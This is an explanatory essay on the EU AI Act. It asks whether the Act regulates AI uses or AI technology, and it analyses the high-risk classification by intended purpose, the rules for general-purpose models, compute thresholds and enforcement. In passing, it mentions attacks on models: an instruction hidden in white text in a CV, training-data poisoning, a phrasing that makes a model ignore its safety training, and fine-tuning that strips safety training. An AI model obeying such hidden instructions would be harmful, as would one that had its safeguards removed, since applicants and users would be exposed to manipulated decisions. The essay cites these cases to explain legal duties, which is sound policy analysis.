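# Does the EU AI Act regulate AI technology or its uses?

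## The claim and how the Act is built

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, signed a much-changed text in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act is often said to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, which accurately describes the 2021 proposal and most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, because those rules depend on the purpose a company gives its product. The description doesn't fit the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which depend on how general and how capable a model is. It also doesn't fit part of a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026, because that part can depend on what a system is able to produce.

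One of the AI Act's designers, in Open Forum's *Understanding Europe's approach to AI*, called it a regulation "focused on the uses of AI, rather than on the technology itself". The designer argued that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, because officials in Beijing track citizens with facial recognition while other people use it for good ends. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still describes a set of risk-based rules "regarding specific uses of AI", and the Council of the EU uses almost the same phrase.

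In *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, Tristan Marcelin writes that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. His description is more accurate than the shorter formula, which leaves out the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission also explains, in its published questions and answers on the Act, that the law covers these models and that the most advanced of them could pose "systemic risks".

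The claim that the Act is technology-neutral, meaning that its rules do not depend on a particular technique, is easy to confuse with this one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that the Act needs no update for AI agents because it is technology-neutral. A rule for every model that can perform a wide range of tasks, however the model was built, would be neutral in this sense, but it would still be a rule about what the technology can do.

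### Product-safety law

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, and the claim about uses follows fairly directly from that choice. Smuha (2025) calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

The EU regulates products as different as toys, lifts and medical devices using a common template, the New Legislative Framework. A law based on this template sets "essential requirements", which are general statements of what a safe product must achieve. Standards bodies, which for AI are the private organisations CEN and CENELEC, then write harmonised standards that turn these requirements into specifications an engineer can follow. Manufacturers don't have to use the standards, but products that follow them are presumed to comply. Before a product goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment,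 a documented check against the requirements. Some manufacturers may do the check themselves, while others must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state. After that, national market surveillance authorities can demand the paperwork and order the product off the market.

The harmonised standards for AI are still incomplete. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

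None of these steps works until somebody has decided what the product is for. If a company sells a pulse-measuring wristband to joggers, it is a fitness gadget, and a reading ten beats off does little harm. If the company sells the same band to detect dangerous heart rhythms, the same error could be fatal. The band is then a medical device, because the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines them by the medical purpose the manufacturer intends. The accuracy the band needs, the evidence the company must gather and the outside scrutiny it faces all change, even though the band itself is the same. The European Commission says that high-risk AI systems are also classified by their intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety law.

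This approach suits a product with one purpose. *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that large language models are difficult to fit into it because people can adapt them to an almost infinite range of purposes, and no one can assess the risks of each in advance. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still under negotiation. According to CERRE (2025), another Brussels think tank, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel regime for general-purpose models to the framework they had built around systems and their contexts.

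The American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, therefore read the finished law in layers. They find a product-safety core, later provisions on general-purpose AI, and several ad hoc pieces, including a right to an explanation of certain AI decisions, which data protection authorities had called for. Both the Act's text and its institutional arrangements support their reading. Conformity assessment, the central device of the core, does not apply to general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises those models instead of the national authorities. A description that fits the core can therefore be accurate for the 2021 draft but misleading about the law in force.

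### Systems, models and the companies behind them

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Because of the word "infers", the Act covers a program that learned from past hires how to rank job applicants, but not a spreadsheet that ranks them by a formula the recruiter typed in, even if the two do the same job. Every rule in the Act therefore concerns a technology in this limited sense, and nobody who says the Act regulates uses denies it. The dispute is over what makes a given rule apply to one AI product and not another.

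An AI model is the trained component inside an AI system. It needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act has a separate chapter only for general-purpose AI models, which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act covers narrower models, such as one that detects cracks in railway track, mainly as parts of systems.

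Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. Under the definitions, which Kaminski and Selbst reproduce, a company can be the provider of a system or a model but the deployer only of a system, so the chapter on models covers the companies that make them and not those that use them.

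Purpose also decides part of what the Act leaves out. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs them. An image classifier that only armed forces use is outside the Act, but it loses that exclusion if its maker also sells it to a city police force. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer's duties. Systems and models that exist solely for scientific research are exempt too, so purpose can decide even whether the rules for general-purpose models apply. The exemption for research and development before a product reaches the market depends instead on the product's stage of development, and would cover a future chatbot as readily as a future medical tool.

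### The groups of rules and when they apply

The Commission usually presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The pyramid has no level for general-purpose models, so the Act's chapters are a better guide to its structure.

| Rules | Place in the Act | Examples of what they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Chapter II | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | 2 February 2025; for intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
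| High-risk systems, listed uses | Chapter III and Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, regulated products | Chapter III and Annex I | AI in medical devices, toys or lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chapter IV | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026; for the marking of output from generative systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 |
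| General-purpose models | Chapter V | Large language models | 2 August 2025; fines for their providers, 2 August 2026 |

Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into none of these groups. The Act requires little of their providers and deployers beyond taking measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that applies to AI of any kind.

Several of these dates are new and come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Secondary sources differ on when the lawmakers adopted it, with Parliament's research service giving 29 May 2026, so the Official Journal is the safer source. There the regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The notes to the regulation date Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision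 to 29 June. The lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026, mainly because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

The high-risk requirements best fit the claim that the Act regulates uses, but because of the delay they do not yet bind anyone in December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models, which fit the claim worst, have applied since August 2025.

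The Omnibus also added an annex of technology codes, with separate entries for symbolic AI, machine learning on text or on images, generative AI, and emerging types such as agents. The codes set out which kinds of system a notified body is competent to assess. They do not determine whether a system is high-risk, so the high-risk rules still do not depend on technology.

### Three questions about each rule

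The phrase "regulates uses" combines three questions that can have different answers: what brings a product under a rule, who has to comply, and what the rule requires of the product itself. A speed limit is about use in all three respects: it applies when someone drives, the driver must obey it, and the car stays as it is. A rule on brakes binds the manufacturer and changes the car. Few of the AI Act's rules are about use in all three respects.

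The Act classes the CV-screening tool as high-risk because of its use, recruitment, which Annex III lists, but it puts the heavier duties on the company that built the tool. That company has to set up a risk management system, draw up technical documentation and put the tool through a conformity assessment before the first sale. The bank has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs and keep its logs, typically for six months or more.

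Some of the developer's duties govern how the system is engineered. As Kaminski and Selbst set out, Article 10 requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act therefore does, to some extent, dictate how developers build software, although these duties apply only because of what the software is for. Purpose also affects what the duties require. The data must be representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so a data set that is good enough for graduate recruitment in one country may not be good enough for warehouse jobs in another.

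Conversely, Chapter V covers providers of general-purpose models because of what the models can do, regardless of how customers use them. But unless a model poses systemic risk, its provider's main duties are to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties do not prescribe an architecture or a level of accuracy.

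## Intended purpose and the high-risk rules

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or if its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists. Both conditions depend mostly on the system's purpose.

### The two routes in Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it is a product covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law requires an outside assessor to check the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans is itself a medical device, so it is high-risk whenever medical-device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check it.

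The July 2026 amendments clarify what counts as a safety component. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a hand between closing doors would be a safety component. Software that chooses which car to send to reduce waiting times normally would not, but it would become one, whatever its maker intended, if a fault in it could open the doors onto an empty shaft. Here the consequences of failure matter more than purpose, but they depend on the job the software does in the lift, not on the technique behind it.

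Even a high-risk product may not have to meet all of the Act's requirements. For cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I, the requirements apply mainly through the laws on those products. For other high-risk products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing law protects people equally well, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited.

Article 6(2) covers uses outside product-safety law. Annex III groups them into eight areas:

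- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed within each area count. The Commission can add uses, but only inside the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already there.

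According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose alone decides whether it falls under Annex III. A system that falls under the annex stays there even if a person makes the final decision. A tool that scores people's credit is high-risk, for example, but one that scores companies' credit is not. Purpose also decides how biometric systems are classified, even though the biometric entries sound most like descriptions of a technology. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside Annex III, but if it also checks the face against an Interpol database, it becomes a high-risk system for remote identification.

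Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an otherwise high-risk system if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether the system qualifies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

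A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions would otherwise qualify, but it doesn't because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

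### How documents establish the purpose

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. An authority can therefore establish the intended purpose from these materials without guessing what the managers had in mind.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but it does not make a system high-risk.

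The provider also has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a CV screener is high-risk even if no one ever buys it. The high-risk rules therefore depend on the use the provider intends for a system, not on what customers do with it.

### The same model, two products

Suppose a company sells a language model inside a spam filter, which estimates whether each email is junk. Annex III doesn't list spam filtering, so the filter is not high-risk. The company then puts the same model, unchanged, into a product that reads CVs and estimates how well each applicant fits a job. Annex III does list the analysis and filtering of job applications, so the change of use makes this product high-risk. The Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply, because estimating a person's suitability from their data is profiling.

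The European Commission draws equally fine lines within recruitment, often between tools that could run on one model:

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | The ranking shapes who advances, even if the recruiter can override it |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the result | Not high-risk | The jobseeker runs it, outside the employer's selection process |
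| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | The choice affects applicants' chances |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It confirms a fact and assesses nothing else |

Another company screens CVs with different technology, a program that applies rules its recruiters wrote by hand. It rejects anyone with under three years' experience, adds ten points for a degree and takes off five for each gap in employment. The use is still the one in Annex III, and the harm could be the same, since a penalty for gaps would fall heavily on women who had taken time out to raise children. But like the recruiter's spreadsheet mentioned earlier, the program is not an AI system, because recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes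 software that only executes rules written by people. Article 6 therefore does not apply, and rejected applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

Software can meet the Act's definition of AI without having learned from data. An expert system, which reasons from knowledge that engineers encoded, can "infer" in the Act's sense. Article 10 allows for high-risk systems of this sort. If the developer trained no model, the article's rules on data apply only to the data sets used for testing.

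The Commission's 2021 proposal was more explicit about technology than the final Act. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, show that the proposal defined AI by a list of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. The final text replaced the list with the broader idea of inference. In both versions, a system must meet the technical definition of AI to be covered, and its purpose then determines whether it is high-risk.

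### Duties that reach into the design

Once the CV screener is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 regulate how its provider builds it. Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks throughout the screener's life, from both its intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and deal with what remains through controls, information and training. It must also test the screener before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. One threshold might be the largest acceptable gap between the rates at which the screener wrongly rejects men and women.

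Article 10 requires the provider to record where the data came from, examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases. This is important for a hiring screener because a model trained on ten years of one firm's hiring decisions can pick up the firm's prejudices along with its standards.

The next three articles concern what other people can find out about the system. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the screener is, when it is likely to go wrong and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

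Under Article 14, the provider must design the screener so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override its rankings and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware that they may trust the rankings too readily.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the most technical. It calls for measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, such as an instruction to the model that an applicant hides in white text on a white page.

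The content of these duties is partly about the technology, because data poisoning threatens only software that is trained on data. The company's spam filter is vulnerable to the same attacks, but these duties don't apply to it.

### Choosing a class by wording

If a provider's own documents establish a system's intended purpose, it seems that the provider can choose the system's classification through its wording. A company could call its applicant-screening tool a "document-ranking assistant", forbid recruitment use in the terms of service and then sell it to HR departments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether a stated purpose outside Annex III is enough to avoid high-risk classification, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use a product.

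Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines adds that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's examples or positioning promote the disclaimed use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. The document-ranking assistant would fail this test if a salesperson demonstrated it on CVs.

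A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would assess parts that work together as one system. National authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

This guidance is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 19 May 2026, before the July amendments to the Act. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them.

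The objection still has some force even if the draft is adopted unchanged. A provider that sincerely excludes recruitment from its tool's intended purpose in all its materials can still sell a tool that would rank CVs very well, and take on no high-risk duties.

### Customers who repurpose a system

Under Article 25(1), whoever changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a bank turns a general chatbot that is not high-risk into a tool for scoring job applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet the same requirements as a company that builds a CV screener from scratch. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

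The bank probably knows little about how the chatbot's developer trained it, so Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to cooperate. Since the July amendments, this expressly includes handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion therefore keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class and frees the provider from having to help a bank that ignores the exclusion, even though that bank takes on all the duties.

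What counts as changing the purpose is less clear. The intended purpose is by definition the original provider's, so the idea of a customer modifying it is a little odd. A bank that builds an internal screening tool on top of a chatbot has surely changed the purpose, but a personnel officer who pastes fifty CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best five may only have misused it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

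### Chatbots and agents

While the Act was still under negotiation, Boine and Rolnick described the difficulty of regulating general models by their intended purpose. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published a proposal that relied heavily on intended purposes. Such models can also do things nobody trained them to do. GPT-4 could play chess, though not well, and researchers had used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers used to predict reoffending. Annex III lists such predictions, so a general model could perform a high-risk task for which its provider had never offered it.

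Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a chatbot that a provider offers for everything, with no specific purpose, counts as intended for all the purposes in Annex III unless the provider rules them out.

This closes the gap on paper but leaves the provider with an awkward choice between complying with the high-risk rules and excluding the listed uses. Complying would be very hard, because Articles 9 to 15 are written for systems with a particular task. Nobody can judge whether the data are representative or the accuracy appropriate without knowing whether the chatbot is meant to mark exams, score borrowers or assess asylum applications. It seems more likely that providers will exclude the listed uses in all their materials, and that business customers who want those uses will become providers under Article 25.

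AI agents, which carry out many actions in sequence with little supervision, are even harder to classify. Suppose a small firm buys an agent sold for office administration, connects it to the company mailbox and asks it to fill a vacancy for a receptionist. The agent might read the applications, reject most of them and invite four people to interview. It would then have screened CVs, although nobody had changed the software or the marketing material that describes its purpose.

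Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and may have little connection to its predefined purpose, so duties do not increase with risk. They also doubt that Article 15 suits agents, because measuring accuracy requires a clear standard for a correct output.

Under the European Commission's draft, an agent is high-risk as a whole if its linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A provider can't exempt one step, such as sorting applications into folders, as a narrow procedural task. This rule covers an agent sold for recruitment, but it covers the office agent only if the provider described that agent so broadly that paragraph 12 applies.

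### Has purpose become capability?

Paragraph 12 covers what a system can do as well as how its provider presents it. A broadly presented system will count as high-risk "in particular" where its capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Gardhouse and colleagues apply this to disclaimers: if the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, merely excluding them will not keep the system out of the high-risk category. On that reading, paragraph 12 comes close to a capability test, because an honest description of a good chatbot would indicate that a large part of the uses listed in Annex III are feasible and foreseeable.

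The wording better supports a narrower reading. A disclaimer fails where the rest of the provider's presentation provides for or promotes the excluded use, so the test depends on what the provider tells people, not on what the system can do. Two companies might sell identical chatbots. The first excludes recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in every document and never demonstrates them, while the second advertises its chatbot as an assistant for any task. Only the second chatbot is high-risk under paragraph 12, whereas a capability test would treat them alike.

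The European Commission likewise says that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. It adds that in practice the tool must not end up selecting or evaluating the person instead of the proposal.

The draft therefore keeps the purpose test, but it counts high-risk uses as intended if the system is capable of them and the provider hasn't excluded them. If a provider advertises a chatbot for any task and excludes nothing, many of the uses listed in Annex III count as intended, whereas very few would for a photo-sharpening tool advertised the same way, because it is capable of so few of them.

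The Court of Justice might not accept this. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "as specified" in its materials, and a provider that never mentioned recruitment could argue that it never specified that use. Foreseeable misuse is also outside the intended purpose, as the European Commission acknowledges two paragraphs before paragraph 12. The Commission's best answer is probably that a use is not misuse until the provider has ruled it out, and that a company advertising a product for any task has specified recruitment as one of them.

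## The rules for general-purpose AI models

A provider can usually keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class by ruling out every Annex III use in its documents. Doing so doesn't exempt the provider from Chapter V, because that chapter's duties depend on what the underlying model can do.

### How the chapter came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council was the first to propose rules for general-purpose AI systems, in December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft still regulated AI according to its intended purpose. Some of the high-risk requirements would have applied to a general-purpose system that could be put to a high-risk use, unless the provider had in good faith excluded all such uses.

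The European Parliament wanted rules for the models themselves. Its June 2023 text defined "foundation models", which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), Parliament wanted developers to look for risks, test their models and document them from an early stage, whatever the final application.

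The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the talks were making progress until 9 November 2023, when some participants in a technical committee of the Council spoke against any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy had changed their positions under pressure from domestic AI companies.

On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to a Reuters report carried in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to compete with the leaders in AI.

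The sentence was a negotiating position, although it reads like a description of the Act. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had pointed out three days earlier that the draft under negotiation already contained rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments wanted to replace those rules with a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Even their alternative dealt with models directly, since developers would have had to publish "model cards" explaining how a model worked, what it could do and what its limits were.

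The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. The deal included binding rules for general-purpose models. The November sentence gives the position of the side that lost on this point, so it is not an accurate summary of the law in force.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that lawmakers could have managed without a separate regime for general-purpose models by holding whoever builds a system responsible for it, regardless of who developed the model. But companies that built systems on other developers' models argued that they couldn't be responsible for risks in those models, while the developers argued that the risks only became real once a model was used in a system. Lawmakers did not want a law that let each blame the other. There was also a perception that some risks came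 from the models themselves, however they were used.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, regardless of the provider's intentions. It does not specify a number of tasks or a standard of competence, which left developers unsure whether their models qualified.

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final threshold is ten times higher and fewer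 models meet it.

The Commission chose computation, or "compute", because it thought it was not feasible to list all the abilities that make a model general. It accepts that compute is an imperfect substitute. A model above the compute threshold can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it can still qualify. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples of specialised models that do not qualify, however much compute went into them. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

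### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

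The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but under the Act such arguments should succeed only in exceptional cases. Because the 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, it has more legal force than the 10^23 figure, which appears only in guidelines.

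The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some describe the model itself, such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page summarises others, including the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access, and its numbers of business and end users. A model can therefore be designated partly because it is popular, which is a fact about its market rather than its technology.

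### The thresholds in numbers

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute needed to train a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives these results:

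| Parameters | Training compute | Position under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the guidelines' 10^23 |
| 7 billion | 6.3 × 10^23 | Normally general-purpose; no presumption of systemic risk |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Normally general-purpose; no presumption of systemic risk |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

With this much data, the presumption applies from about 111 billion parameters. A model with 110 billion would fall just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, though hardly anyone could tell the two models apart by using them. The provider of the smaller model would also have to track any further computation, because under recital 111 the total includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of synthetic training data. Another 2 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning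 would put the model over the threshold.

The bigger difficulty is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability a year later. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that two-year drop is equivalent to going from 111 billion parameters to about 3 billion. About seven months later, the same capability would take less than 10^23 operations, and the model would no longer meet even the guidelines' test for being general-purpose.

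Whether this is a defect depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch models with a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, it should come down every year as that ability takes less compute to achieve. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that definition, a model that only matches the best of two years ago may not qualify, and if the leading developers keep using more compute, the threshold should arguably go up. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which could mean raising or lowering it. The figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

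### Duties and enforcement

Article 53 contains the basic duties described earlier. Providers must document the model's architecture, training process, test results and energy consumption, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model a good understanding of what it can and can't do, so that those companies can meet their own obligations. For example, a company that builds a CV screener on somebody else's model will need this information to comply with the high-risk rules.

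According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply either set of documents. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission adds that they may not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk. The exemption therefore depends on both how the provider releases the model and how capable the model is.

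Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other threats. The risk assessment must cover risks from the model's development, release and use, so the provider has to consider uses in general, but the duty does not depend on any particular use.

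Meyers and colleagues point out a gap in the rules for models without systemic risk. Providers of these models do not have to monitor them after release or report serious incidents. If a 70-billion-parameter model of this kind began giving dangerous medical advice in a dozen apps, Chapter V would not require its developer to tell anyone.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document finished in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security includes access for independent outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code is a way to meet legal duties, whereas France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code to replace them.

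The Commission enforces Chapter V through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments also widened the AI Office's power over AI systems. Under the new Article 75, the Office has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties. The Office would supervise a CV screener that OpenAI sold and ran on its own GPT model, but a national authority would supervise an identical screener that a start-up sold on the same model. In this example, the supervisor depends on ownership rather than on technology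 or purpose. The exceptions depend largely on use, however, and national authorities still supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, among others.

### Is the chapter based on risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules for general-purpose models are inconsistent with a risk-based approach. The Act gives this objection some support, because Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, yet Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model without an estimate of either. A company must write a copyright policy and a summary of its training data even if its general-purpose model is mediocre and has only two hundred users, while a firm that sells a narrow model for pricing flood insurance has no duties under the chapter.

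The usual reply starts from Bruegel's point that nobody can assess so many uses one by one. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on one model, and a certain phrasing makes the model ignore its safety training. Under rules that covered only uses, most of those companies would have no duty to look for the flaw, because their products are not high-risk, and few would have enough access to the model to find it. The model's developer could find the flaw and fix it for all of them. Rules based on intended purposes would also miss some of the worst possible uses, such as cyberattacks, because no provider sells a model for them.

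This seems like a good argument for placing duties on model developers, but it doesn't show that compute is the right way to choose which ones.

 

Meyers and colleagues argue that both thresholds break with technological neutrality because they replace the question of what a model can do with a single technical measurement. They expect companies and officials to spend their effort counting operations or staying under the limit. They also expect the measure to miss capable models. Distillation, for instance, trains a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost, and the small model may inherit the large one's risks. The guidelines treat the small model as part of the original if the original's provider does the distilling, but not if an outsider does.

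The treatment of modified models raises a similar problem. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and a model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Removing a model's safety training would take a tiny fraction of that, so a company that did so would not normally become the provider of a new model.

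Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead, which is technology-neutral and harder to manipulate. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop models, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although Meyers and colleagues say the views are their own. But the number of users is known only after release, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts and outsiders can check it. A model with few users can also do great harm if one of them is planning an attack. Compute is probably defensible as a first filter if the Commission keeps the threshold up to date and actually uses its power to designate models below it. Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience.

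### Models that stay outside

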